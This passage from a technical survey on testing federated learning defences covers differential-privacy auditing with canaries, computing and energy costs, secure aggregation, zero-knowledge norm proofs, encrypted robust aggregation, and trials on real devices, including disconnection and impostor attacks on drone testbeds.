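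Client-level noise harms the model much more in a small federation. For a single release with $\delta=10^{-6}$, Andrew and colleagues give a noise level of 4.22 times the clipping length for $\varepsilon=1$. Averaged over 5,000 phones, this noise is less than a thousandth of the clipping length in each parameter, but averaged over five hospitals it is 84% of that length. This fits *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), where client-level noise made training diverge with five organisations.

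Record-level noise reduced accuracy less in the same work, though the loss was still considerable. On Texas100 hospital records, with all the data in one place, $\varepsilon=8$ lowered accuracy from 53% to 42% and the AUC of a loss-based attack from 0.79 to 0.55.

### Deriving the audit bound

An audit runs a membership attack and calculates how large $\varepsilon$ must be for the attack to work that well. Let $R$ be the set of outputs for which the attacker says "member". If the target's data was in training, the probability of an output in $R$ is the TPR. If it was not, the probability is the FPR. The definition then becomes

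$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

With a TPR of 10%, an FPR of 1% and a negligible $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Applying the same argument to the answer "non-member" gives a second bound, which here is $\ln(0.99/0.90)$, or about 0.1. The auditor keeps the larger of the two.

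The auditor has to estimate the true rates from a limited number of trials. To assert a bound with 95% confidence, the auditor replaces the measured TPR with the lowest plausible value and the measured FPR with the highest. The table uses Clopper–Pearson limits, which are exact confidence limits for proportions. Every row is calculated for a measured TPR of 10% and a measured FPR of 1%.

| Trials with the target, and again without | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | $\varepsilon$ is at least |
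|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 2.3 |

With 100 trials, the auditor cannot assert any leakage at all, although the measured rates are the same.

The auditor should choose the decision threshold on separate trials, because picking the best threshold after seeing the results exaggerates the leakage. One method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing framework, takes the highest upper confidence limit over all thresholds. This is a cautious estimate of risk, but it cannot prove that a system's privacy loss exceeds the promised $\varepsilon$.

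### Audits built for federated learning

Early audits required training the model thousands of times, which is impractical when one training run takes days on phones. Newer methods plant artificial participants or examples, called canaries, in a single run.

*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) audits individual rounds. A rogue client designs an example, called a canary, whose gradient is nearly perpendicular to everyone else's, so that its effect stands out in the sum. The server freezes the model and runs 100 test rounds, including the canary in about half of them. The auditor measures how far each noisy sum points in the canary's direction, works out $\varepsilon$ for that round and combines the rounds into a figure for the whole run.

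On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, CANIFE measured an $\varepsilon$ of about 6 for a model with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 50. Designing a canary took up to ten minutes on a laptop processor. The 100 test rounds in each audit are a greater burden, because clients do work that does not improve the model. With only 100 trials, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ for a round cannot exceed 3.89, however much the round leaks.

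Andrew and colleagues' one-shot method needs no test rounds. It plants canary clients that send random updates, scaled to the clipping length. The auditor does not have to design these updates, because random directions in a model with millions of parameters are almost perpendicular to one another and to real updates. After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's update and the final model. For a canary that took no part in training, this cosine has a known distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. If the planted canaries have clearly higher cosines, the model has memorised them.

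The test used StackOverflow, with 341,000 real clients that each took part once, 1,000 canaries and a model of 4.1 million parameters. It compared an attacker who sees the update in every round with one who sees only the final model.

| Proved $\varepsilon$ | Every round: estimate | Every round: 95% lower bound | Final model: estimate | Final model: 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
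| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimates come from fitting bell curves to the cosines and extrapolating far beyond the data. One estimate, 382, exceeds the proved maximum of 300, so it must be too high. The lower bounds don't rely on this extrapolation, but with 1,000 canaries they cannot exceed 6.24, even if the attack makes no errors.

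The canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The reassuring results for the final model do not apply to an attacker who controls several phones and collects intermediate models. They also depend on each client taking part only once. The estimates rose sharply when canaries took part up to eight times.

Andrew and colleagues also ran both methods on FashionMNIST with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 34.5. The one-shot method gave an estimate of 6.8, and CANIFE gave 0.88. A direct attack gave an average lower bound of 1.82, so CANIFE underestimated what that attacker could learn. Part of this gap arises because the direct attacker can send any update, while CANIFE's rogue client can choose only its data.

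*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audited Private Evolution, which produces synthetic text from clients' data without training on it. The server sends out candidate texts, clients vote for those closest to their own, and the server sees only a noisy count of the votes. The auditors replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidates with texts meant to attract a planted client's votes. The proved $\varepsilon$ was 1.70.

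| Planted client and candidates | Measured lower bound on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Real user, unchanged list | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Real user, best-chosen paraphrases | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Invented user with random strings | 1.09 to 1.11 |

Much of the gap for real users thus came from their ordinary text, which other people's votes helped to hide. Someone with very unusual text would be closer to the invented user. Each figure required a million trials with the planted client and a million without. Aketi and colleagues consider such tight audits too resource-intensive for production systems.

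### When measured and proved values disagree

Maddock and colleagues say that deployed systems often accept a large $\varepsilon$ to preserve accuracy, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives $\varepsilon=10$ as an example of a common training level. Guarantees at that level rule out very little. At an FPR of 1%, $\varepsilon=1$ limits any attack to a TPR of about 2.7%, but $\varepsilon=8$ allows up to 99.97%. An operator who looked only at the proof would have little reason to prefer $\varepsilon=8$ to no noise, even though the noise added at $\varepsilon=8$ nearly defeated the loss-based attack on Texas100.

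The proof also doesn't show which of two systems with the same guarantee leaks less in practice. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes evidence that configurations with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can leak quite different amounts if they use different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps. Running the same attack on each configuration can help an operator choose between them.

Relying on attacks to test a defence is risky because a better attack may appear. A red-team event run by NIST, the US standards agency, shows how quickly this can happen. Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from genetic data, adding record-level noise during their own training. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports that at $\varepsilon=200$ and an FPR of 1%, LiRA found no members, while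 an attack that combined seven classifiers with the loss found 30.8% of them. Neither attack found any members at $\varepsilon=10$.

A tester who had run only LiRA would have concluded that $\varepsilon=200$ was safe. Both attacks failed at $\varepsilon=10$, but this is also weak evidence of safety, because the blind evaluation had only 73 records. Even with no false positives among 73 non-members, the true FPR could be as high as 4%, so the test was too small to measure performance at a 1% FPR.

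Better statistics can bring an audit's lower bound much closer to the proved $\varepsilon$ without any change to the system. For a CIFAR-10 model trained in one place with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 8, two earlier single-run audits gave lower bounds of about 3.3 and 4.7. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) obtained about 6.7 by using each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. Its auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step, so the result does not show what an outsider could learn from the finished model. But *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) cites nearly tight audits even for attackers who see only the finished model. Low values such as those on StackOverflow may therefore partly reflect a weak attack.

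An audit can reveal an error in a differential privacy guarantee but cannot prove the guarantee correct. If the audit's lower bound exceeds the proved $\varepsilon$ for the same kind of attacker and the same definition of neighbouring datasets, the code or the proof is almost certainly wrong. If the lower bound is smaller, the true $\varepsilon$ may lie anywhere between the two, so the operator can promise clients only the proved value.

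## Measuring cost, and testing defences in combination

A defence can pass every attack test and still be too slow, drain too much battery or stop another defence from working, so these problems need separate tests.

### What to measure and where

| Cost | Where | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Server and client | Seconds per round, at several numbers of clients |
| Memory | Server and client | The peak, because a device that runs out cannot take part |
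| Energy | Client | Joules per round, beyond what the idle device uses |
| Traffic | Server and client | Bytes sent and received, including keys and proofs |
| Storage | Server | Bytes kept from one round to the next |
| Exchanges | Whole system | How often the server must write to clients and wait for replies within one round |
| Time to a fixed accuracy | Whole system | Hours until the model reaches a chosen accuracy and stays there |

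The time to reach a fixed accuracy matters most to an operator, because a defence that adds little work per round may need more rounds. Suppose an undefended model reaches 80% accuracy after 200 rounds of 30 seconds, or 100 minutes. A robust rule adds 0.1 seconds (0.3%) to each round but needs 300 rounds to reach the same accuracy. Training then takes about 150 minutes, which is 50% longer, and each client's traffic also rises by half.

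A simulator's running time is a poor substitute for these measurements because it depends on the software. With 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues ran training over seven times faster in their own library than in FLPoison, because their library trains several clients in parallel. That difference would not exist in a real federation, where clients always train in parallel.

### How the server's work grows

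Let $n$ be the number of clients in a round and $d$ the number of parameters.

| Rule | Work per round grows with | Server memory grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, norm clipping | $nd$ | $d$ |
| FLTrust | $nd$, plus training on the server's own data | $d$ |
| Median, trimmed mean | $nd\log n$, if the server sorts the values | $nd$ |
| Krum, MultiKrum | $n^2d$ | $nd$ |

The mean needs little memory because the server can add each update to a running total and discard it. The median and Krum need all the updates at once.

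Krum compares every pair of updates, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ distances. That is 4,950 for 100 clients and 499,500 for 1,000, so ten times as many clients take about a hundred times as much work. For a model with a million parameters, each distance takes about three million additions, subtractions and multiplications. A server that performs 100 billion of these per second needs 0.15 seconds for 100 clients, 15 seconds for 1,000 and over six minutes for 5,000 clients (the top of the range Avent and colleagues gave for phones). At four bytes per parameter, 1,000 updates take up 4 GB of memory.

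Small tests do not reveal this growth. Dao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per round for the plain mean, 0.33 for the median and 0.44 for Krum. The median cannot be faster to compute than the mean, so fixed overheads probably account for most of these times. Their image tests use only 10 or 30 clients per round, so Krum compares only 45 or 435 pairs of updates. A tester should time the rule with at least three different numbers of clients, up to the largest the system will use.

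### The storage and traffic of FedRecover

FedRecover repairs a poisoned model using a record of every client's past updates. Khan and colleagues put the storage for an MNIST model at about 200 GB over 1,000 rounds of FedSGD. With 100 clients, the server keeps 100,000 updates, so each update takes about 2 MB, enough for roughly 500,000 parameters at four bytes each. (Their list of settings gives 2,000 rounds for MNIST, which would make each update about 1 MB.) A model with 100 million parameters would need 40 TB for the same number of clients and rounds. FLDetector needs updates from only the last few rounds, and ten rounds of 2 MB updates from 100 clients take up 2 GB.

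FedRecover also needs traffic, because it estimates most updates but still asks clients for exact ones in some rounds. If the original training lasted $T$ rounds, the number of such rounds is at least

$$T_w+\frac{T-T_w-T_f}{T_c}+T_f.$$

Clients send exact updates in the first $T_w$ rounds, the last $T_f$ rounds and every $T_c$-th round in between. With 200 rounds, 20 at the start and a correction every ten rounds, clients send exact updates in 38 rounds plus a few at the end.

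Retraining from scratch for 40 rounds takes about as much traffic, and it beat FedRecover by four points in Khan and colleagues' comparison. The 200 rounds match their settings for FEMNIST, which had 300 clients and nearly the same network as MNIST. At 2 MB per update, the server would have stored about 120 GB for FedRecover, which produced the worse model. Storing the updates is also a privacy risk, since anyone who steals them can try gradient inversion on each one.

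### Energy on client devices

To measure energy, the tester reads the device's power draw at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results. A board that draws 10 watts during 60 seconds of training uses 600 joules. If it draws 4 watts when idle, it would have used 240 joules in that time anyway, so training accounts for the other 360.

*DART* (Bekdache and Shanbhag, 2025) measured clients' resource use on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for cameras and robots. The methods it compared make a model robust to noise, blur and bad weather in its input images. They do not defend against poisoning, so the figures below illustrate how to measure resource use but do not show how much a poisoning defence would need. Each figure is a multiple of FedAvg's resource use, for a ResNet-18 trained on small images in batches of 64.

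| Method | Arithmetic operations | Memory | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| FedAFA | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| FedAugMix | 3.00 | 2.57 | 2.64 | 2.90 |
| FedPrime | 3.00 | 2.57 | 21.46 | 5.73 |

FedAugMix and FedPrime perform the same number of operations, but FedPrime takes eight times as long and uses twice the energy. A tester who counted only operations would have rated them equal. Dividing energy by time shows that the board drew about a quarter as much power under FedPrime as under FedAvg, which suggests that the graphics processor spent most of its time waiting, perhaps for the altered images.

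Bekdache and Shanbhag point out that training for fewer passes would save time and energy but not memory. Their own method moves the extra training to the server, where the resources it uses still have to be counted. The same measurements would suit poisoning defences that run on clients, such as FLIP, in which each client reconstructs possible triggers and trains against them. These measurements require real devices, which the next section covers.

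### Secure aggregation with three clients

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the sum. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 5, 3 and 4. A and B share the mask 20, A and C share 7, and B and C share 11.

| Client | Update | Masks | Masked value | Value sent |
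|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20, +7 | 32 | 32 |
| B | 3 | −20, +11 | −6 | 94 |
| C | 4 | −7, −11 | −14 | 86 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 | 212 |

The last column uses clock arithmetic with 100 numbers, so −6 becomes 94 and 212 becomes 12. Because the numbers wrap around, a masked value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, whatever the update was. The server learns only that the sum is 12.

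If C loses its connection before sending, the server gets 32 + 94 = 126, which is 26 modulo 100, although the remaining updates add up to 8. The difference of 18 comes from C's two masks, which no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another pieces of the secrets used to generate their masks in advance, so that if one drops out, enough of the remaining clients can together rebuild its masks. This requires further exchanges with the server.

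The masks themselves add little traffic, because two clients can generate a long mask from a short shared key. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) report that an efficient version uses 1,030 KB of traffic per client for 1,000 clients and 262,144 parameters, compared with 705 KB for sending the update openly.

A sum can still reveal an update. If A and B work with the server, they can subtract their total of 8 from the sum of 12 and learn that C sent 4. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, cite earlier research on two further risks. The server can compare sums from rounds with overlapping groups of clients, and a malicious server can send different clients different models so that one client's data stand out. Clients can detect the second attack by comparing short fingerprints of the models they received.

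### Why the masks disable most poisoning defences

Now suppose C is malicious and its update is −50 instead of 4. After masking, C sends 32, the same value that honest client A sent. The sum becomes −42, and the server cannot tell which client caused it. The median of the three masked values is 32, which is unrelated to the median of the updates.

Dao and colleagues assume a server that can read every update, so their results don't apply to a system with secure aggregation unless that system can run the same rule on hidden updates.

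One compromise is to mask updates within small groups, so the server sees only each group's average and takes the median of those averages. Each client is then hidden among fewer others, and one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that two adaptive attackers among 20 clients were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a median of group means.

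### Proving that a hidden update is within a limit

Norm clipping is the easiest defence to combine with masks, because it checks each update separately. The server cannot clip an update hidden by a mask, and a malicious client would not clip its own. The client can instead attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the masked update is within a limit without revealing anything else about it.

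*RoFL* (2021) describes a system in which the client sends a commitment for every parameter, an encrypted value that it cannot change later, and proves that each parameter lies in the permitted range. Limiting the update's total length adds traffic, because the client must also commit to the square of every parameter. ACORN, by Bell and colleagues, avoids most of this traffic by committing to the whole update in 32 bytes. EIFFeL instead has the clients check pieces of one another's updates.

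The table gives Bell and colleagues' figures for traffic per client, with a limit on each parameter and up to 5% of clients malicious. They extrapolated the values marked with an asterisk.

| System | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,144 parameters | If an update breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open updates | 31 KB | 705 KB | Server can remove it |
| Secure aggregation alone | 45 KB | 1,030 KB | Nobody notices |
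| RoFL | over 2 MB* | over 51 MB | The round fails |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB* | System removes it |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB | The round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB | System removes it |

ACORN-detect adds almost no traffic, but a single attacker can stop training by sending an invalid update every time the server picks it. ACORN-robust removes the attacker, with an overhead that depends on the number of attackers. When Bell and colleagues allowed for a third of the clients to be malicious and a third to drop out, its traffic rose from 1.35 MB to 14 MB.

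Computing time may be the tighter constraint for phones. An ACORN-detect client needed just under 80 seconds on a laptop for 250,000 parameters. The work grows in proportion to the model's size, so a million parameters would take about five minutes per round on the laptop, and longer on a phone.

ACORN-robust also needs 9 to 13 exchanges per round, which Ma and colleagues reduce to three in Armadillo. They simulated the waiting time for a protocol that fails once 10% of clients have dropped out. With three exchanges, it can lose 3.3% of clients in each, and the server has to wait 12 seconds per exchange for enough replies, or 36 seconds in total. With nine exchanges, it can lose only 1.1% in each, so the server has to wait 22.5 seconds per exchange for slower clients, or just over 200 seconds in total. Including computation, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds for 1,000 clients, and ACORN-robust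 took at least 203 to 341.

This comparison has limits. Nobody had implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computing costs from the operations it requires. They tested models of at most about 16,000 parameters, far smaller than most image models. Armadillo also sends 32 bytes per parameter, so an update with 262,144 parameters would take about 8.4 MB, six times the traffic of ACORN-robust. Each parameter of an update must also be a whole number from −6 to 6. Such coarse rounding could slow training, so a tester should train a model with it before accepting the time savings.

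### What a norm limit stops

A norm limit works well against attackers who enlarge their updates, but poorly against those who spread the attack over many rounds. The table shows Dao and colleagues' attack success rates with and without norm clipping. Their server clipped the updates itself, but a proof enforces the same kind of limit.

| Attack | Dataset | Plain mean | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
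| Enlarged updates in a single round | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Enlarged updates in a single round | FEMNIST | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Rare inputs, over many rounds | CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Rare inputs, over many rounds | FEMNIST | 91.6% | 93.8% |

Bell and colleagues recommend norm limits, but they also cite RoFL's finding that these limits don't stop continuous attacks on rare inputs. *Hammer and Anvil* reports that on CIFAR-10, a single adaptive attacker among 20 clients defeated every limit that still let the model learn properly. A much lower limit would stop the attack but greatly reduce accuracy. The evidence is more favourable for untargeted poisoning in very large federations, where Shejwalkar and colleagues found clipping sufficient at the small shares of attackers they consider realistic.

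The type of limit matters too. Suppose honest updates have length 1 in a model with a million parameters, so that a typical entry is 0.001. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest will be around 0.005, and a limit on each parameter has to allow for it. An attacker can then set every entry to 0.005 and send an update five times as long as an honest one. A limit on total length would rule this out, so proving that updates meet such a limit can be worth the extra work.

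Masks also make the limit harder to choose, because the server cannot see how long honest updates are. The server could have each client report, within the masked sum, whether its update exceeded the current limit, and adjust the limit until about one client in ten reports exceeding it.

### Robust rules on encrypted updates

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on encrypted updates. It needs at least two servers, one of which must be honest. All the clients multiply their updates by the same secret number $r$ before the servers compare them. For Krum, the servers decrypt only the squared distances between updates, each multiplied by $r^2$. If the updates are 1.0, 1.1 and −20 and $r$ is 7, the distances between them change from 0.1, 21 and 21.1 to 0.7, 147 and 147.7. Their order stays the same, so Krum chooses the same update.

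The table gives the traffic for a model with 100,000 parameters and two servers.

| Clients | Norm limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 GB | 0.026 GB | 0.061 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 50 | 0.005 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.82 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 100 | 0.005 GB | 0.26 GB | 2.3 GB | 13.0 GB |
| 200 | 0.005 GB | 0.53 GB | 5.9 GB | 26.2 GB |

100 such updates take up 40 MB unencrypted, so encrypted Krum needs over 300 times as much traffic. Its traffic quadruples from 50 to 100 clients, as does the number of pairs. The number of pairs quadruples again from 100 to 200 clients, but the reported traffic only doubles, so the true figure for 200 clients may be nearer 52 GB.

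The decrypted values may also reveal more than the designers intended. For FLTrust, the servers decrypt the product of $r$, the client's value and the server's own value for each parameter. The server knows its own values and can divide them out, which leaves the client's entire update multiplied by $r$. The usual gradient-inversion attack compares only the directions of gradients, so the attacker does not need $r$. Kasyap and colleagues add a small random number to each decrypted value but keep it too small to change the order of the clients, so it probably hides little. A tester should run the inversion attack on everything the servers decrypt, not only on the final sum.

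The poisoning results of Kasyap and colleagues also need caution. They report only a minimal loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with up to 40% of clients malicious. When Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with only 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10 than on any other dataset. Encryption cannot make an aggregation rule more robust, so the difference must come from the attack, how the data was divided or other settings.

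The servers themselves may cheat, for instance by leaving out an honest client. *PRoVeFL* has the servers check each other's calculations. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it measured the similarity of the updates, excluded those below a threshold and averaged the rest correctly. The proof does not reveal the updates, or even how many the server rejected. But the server needs the updates to construct the proof, so this protects clients against a wrong result but does not keep their updates private from the server.

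### When noise weakens a backdoor

Differential privacy limits the influence of every client, including malicious ones. Suppose that the server clips all updates to length $C$, averages $n$ of them and adds noise with standard deviation $zC/n$ to each parameter. An attacker who takes part in every round can push the model by $C/n$ per round in a chosen direction. Over $T$ rounds the pushes add up to $TC/n$, while the random noise in that direction partly cancels and grows only to $\sqrt T\,zC/n$. The ratio of attack to noise is therefore

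$$\frac{TC/n}{\sqrt T\,zC/n}=\frac{\sqrt T}{z}.$$

With $z=1$, a single push is no larger than the noise, but after 100 rounds the accumulated attack is ten times as large as the accumulated noise. With $z=4.22$, the level that gives $\varepsilon=1$ for a single release, it is still 2.4 times as large. The calculation leaves out honest clients, whose training may undo part of the attack. It suggests that noise can obscure a brief backdoor attack but should be combined with other defences against a long one.

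The privacy guarantee also directly limits poisoning. If the whole training run has a client-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, one attacker can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e$. An error that would otherwise occur in 1% of training runs could occur in at most 2.7%. With five attackers the factor is $e^5$, about 148, which puts the bound for this error above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits it.

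### When noise hides an attacker

Clients that do not trust the server add noise to their updates before sending them, which can make a robust aggregation rule fail. If honest updates have length 1 in a model with a million parameters, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, the noise in each update has a length of about 10. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 200, nearly all of it due to noise.

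An attacker does not have to add noise to its own update. If it sends a noise-free update at a distance $D$ from the honest mean, its squared distance to each honest update is about $100+D^2$. As long as $D$ is below 10, the attacker's update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, and Krum selects it. The attacker could therefore send an update in the opposite direction that is about nine times as long as an honest one before noise. A Little Is Enough benefits similarly under the median, because it shifts the attackers' updates by a multiple of the spread of honest values, which the noise increases.

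Adding the noise after the robust rule avoids this problem, but the server then receives the updates without noise, and this method may need much more noise. The amount needed depends on the largest change that one client can cause. With 100 clients and updates clipped to length 1, replacing one client's update moves the mean by at most 0.02. The same replacement can make Krum choose an update pointing the opposite way, which moves the result by 2. In the worst case, Krum therefore needs 100 times as much noise as the mean for the same guarantee.

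*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) combines a filter based on clients' reputations with differential privacy and encrypted aggregation in a system for detecting intrusions in industrial networks. They report 96.8% accuracy, resistance to attacks when 40% of clients are malicious, and 18% more computation than an unprotected system. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show whether the noise added for differential privacy helped or hindered the filter.

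### Separating the effects of combined defences

To find out what each part contributes, a tester can run the same attack on the same random seeds with the parts switched on one at a time:

| Run | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | Damage without any defence |
| Clipping | Effect of limiting each client |
| Clipping and noise | Effect of the noise on the attack |
| Clipping and a robust rule | Effect of the rule |
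| Clipping, a robust rule and noise | Whether the noise weakens the rule |

Each run also needs a counterpart without an attack. Suppose a backdoor succeeds 60% of the time under the plain mean, 25% with clipping and 23% with clipping and noise. Clipping then accounts for 35 of the 37 percentage points by which the backdoor's success falls, so the noise is worth its loss of accuracy only for the privacy it provides. If the robust rule alone holds the backdoor to 10% but the full combination allows 40%, the noise is making malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

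The privacy tests should also use the full combination of defences, because a check on hidden updates can give the server new information to use in an attack. In runs where clients add noise, the malicious clients should add none, since a real attacker would leave it out.

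## Testing on real devices and networks

Most published tests of defences use one server to simulate all the clients. *An Empirical Study of Federated Learning on IoT-Edge Devices* (Wong, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023) compared such a simulation with real hardware. The researchers trained the same small network on the same CIFAR-10 images, first with eight simulated clients and then with eight real devices of one type at a time, such as the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, or the Jetson Nano, a similar board with a graphics processor.

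| Clients | Accuracy | Training time per round | Time to send an update and receive the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 66.7% | 1.5 s | 3.9 s |
| Jetson Nano | 66.0% | 5.2 s | 12.9 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 66.4% | 22.7 s | 25.5 s |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | 66.2% | 161 s | 52.5 s |

Accuracy hardly differed between the real devices and the simulation, but training took about 100 times as long on a Raspberry Pi 3. Network delays were also hard to predict. Halving the bandwidth from 100 to 50 megabits per second roughly quadrupled the exchange time, whereas a simple simulator would have predicted a doubling.

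The server waited for every client in this test, so the hardware could affect only how long it took. A server with a deadline leaves out slow clients, which can change whether a defence works.

### How slow clients change a defence's result

A training deadline can raise the attackers' share of clients by excluding slower devices. In one test, Wong and colleagues used 12 Pi 3s, 12 Pi 4s and eight Jetsons. Suppose four of the Jetsons are malicious, which is 12.5% of the clients. A trimmed mean that drops 15% of the values from each end can remove all four attackers' values. If the server allows only 100 seconds for training, all the Pi 3s miss the deadline. The attackers are then four of 20 clients, or 20%, and the trimmed mean no longer drops enough values to remove them all.

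If the server accepts late updates, a filter may mistake them for attacks. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, its best value is 10, and honest clients move it a quarter of the remaining distance each round. They send an update of 2.5 in the first round and about 1.05 in the fourth. A slow client that started from the first model but reports in the fourth round still sends 2.5. A filter that rejects updates more than twice the median size would remove this honest client. The server can reduce such errors by recording which version of the model each update started from and comparing updates from the same version. Loosening the filter instead would give attackers the leeway that PoiSAFL exploits.

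Slow clients may also have unusual data. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) point out in *RELIEF* that the cheapest wearable devices have the slowest processors and the fewest sensors. They measured the cosine similarity between honest updates to the part of a model that handles accelerometer readings, which every device in their test could supply. It was 0.78 between two devices with all four types of sensor, but 0.41 between one of these and a device with only an accelerometer. For updates of length 1, the squared distance that Krum uses is $2(1-\cos\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between them. This is 0.44 for the first pair and 1.18 for the second, so Krum would tend to treat the cheap devices as outliers. Wu and colleagues did not test a poisoning defence, so this is a prediction.

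### Testbeds that measured only training

In *Flotilla*, Banerjee, Modi and colleagues (2025) describe software that runs the same training code in simulation, in containers and on real devices. A container is an isolated environment for a program, and one machine can run many to stand in for clients. The team used 46 Raspberry Pis of three types, 12 Jetsons of four types, and groups of 208 and 1,080 containers.

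They compared FedAvg and a simple asynchronous version of it with three methods that select or group clients by speed or data. In nearly all of 14 combinations of model, hardware and data, one of the two simple methods was the best or close to it. This contradicted some of the simulation results that the inventors of the more complex methods had published. FedAT, one of the complex methods, assumes that devices of the same type take the same time, but on one type of Jetson the middle half of the round times ranged from 262 to 311 seconds. A defence that judges clients by their timing would face the same variation.

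Heat caused outright failures. Two of the methods often picked the same few devices, which overheated. One training run on the Jetsons never got past 16,000 seconds despite many attempts. A defence that selects clients with a good record more often could overheat its most trusted devices in the same way.

The server software can make clients late. When 100 of the 1,080 containers trained in each round, Flower, a widely used platform, sent its requests in waves. The last client received its request about nine seconds after the first, so a short deadline would penalise clients for their place in the queue. Flotilla avoids these waves, but it waits 1.5 times as long as the slowest client needed in an initial speed test. Clients report their own test results, so a tester should check whether a malicious client can delay every round by reporting a very slow time.

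In *Demo*, Feng, Huber and colleagues (2025) built a much smaller testbed for peer-to-peer training, with three Raspberry Pi 4s and one Jetson Nano on a wired network. With every device linked to every other, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82% on MNIST and 81% on FashionMNIST. Training in four containers gave the same scores in much less time. On FashionMNIST, the score fell to 68.8% when the devices formed a ring and 64.9% with random links. Feng and colleagues also measured memory, traffic and energy, but they ran no attacks. The layout would also affect attacks, because a device in a ring has only two neighbours, so one malicious neighbour supplies half of what it receives.

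### Disconnecting and impersonating drones

Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, attacked real wireless links but did not test a robust aggregation rule. Ten Raspberry Pis stood in for drones and trained on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds, as did seven Jetsons in a separate test. Another Pi sent forged Wi-Fi messages that made clients disconnect. Starting in the fifth round, it cut off 20% of the clients, then 40%, then 60% and, in the Pi test only, 80%.

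| Devices and data | Final accuracy without attack | Final accuracy with attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pis, evenly mixed | 57.0% | 49.8% | 7.2 |
| Pis, uneven | 55.4% | 39.6% | 15.8 |
| Jetsons, evenly mixed | 73.4% | 71.1% | 2.3 |
| Jetsons, uneven | 76.3% | 68.4% | 7.9 |

Uneven data made the losses larger, probably because a missing client may hold most of the examples of some class. With evenly mixed data, accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.1% when Banerjee and colleagues shut down 89 of 208 containers.

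Sabo and colleagues suggest that faster processors protected the Jetsons. This is doubtful, because a faster processor does not change the result of a fixed number of training steps. The Jetsons also faced a weaker attack, and chance may have played a part. Without an attack, the Jetsons did better on uneven data than on evenly mixed data, which is the reverse of the usual result. A loss of 2.3 points therefore means little without repeated runs, which Sabo and colleagues themselves call for.

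Attackers could also defeat a robust aggregation rule by disconnecting honest clients. Krum's guarantee covers two attackers among ten clients but not among six, so two attackers could void the guarantee by cutting off four of the eight honest clients.

In a second test, with five clients, the attacker had also stolen one client's key. The Flower server refused a second connection while the real client was online. About a minute after the attack disconnected that client, the server accepted the impostor, and it used the impostor's updates in the next two rounds. It logged the disconnection as an ordinary failure. The training loss kept falling, so the test shows that an impostor can join the training but not how much damage it could do. If a defence tied trust scores to keys, the impostor would receive the victim's good score.

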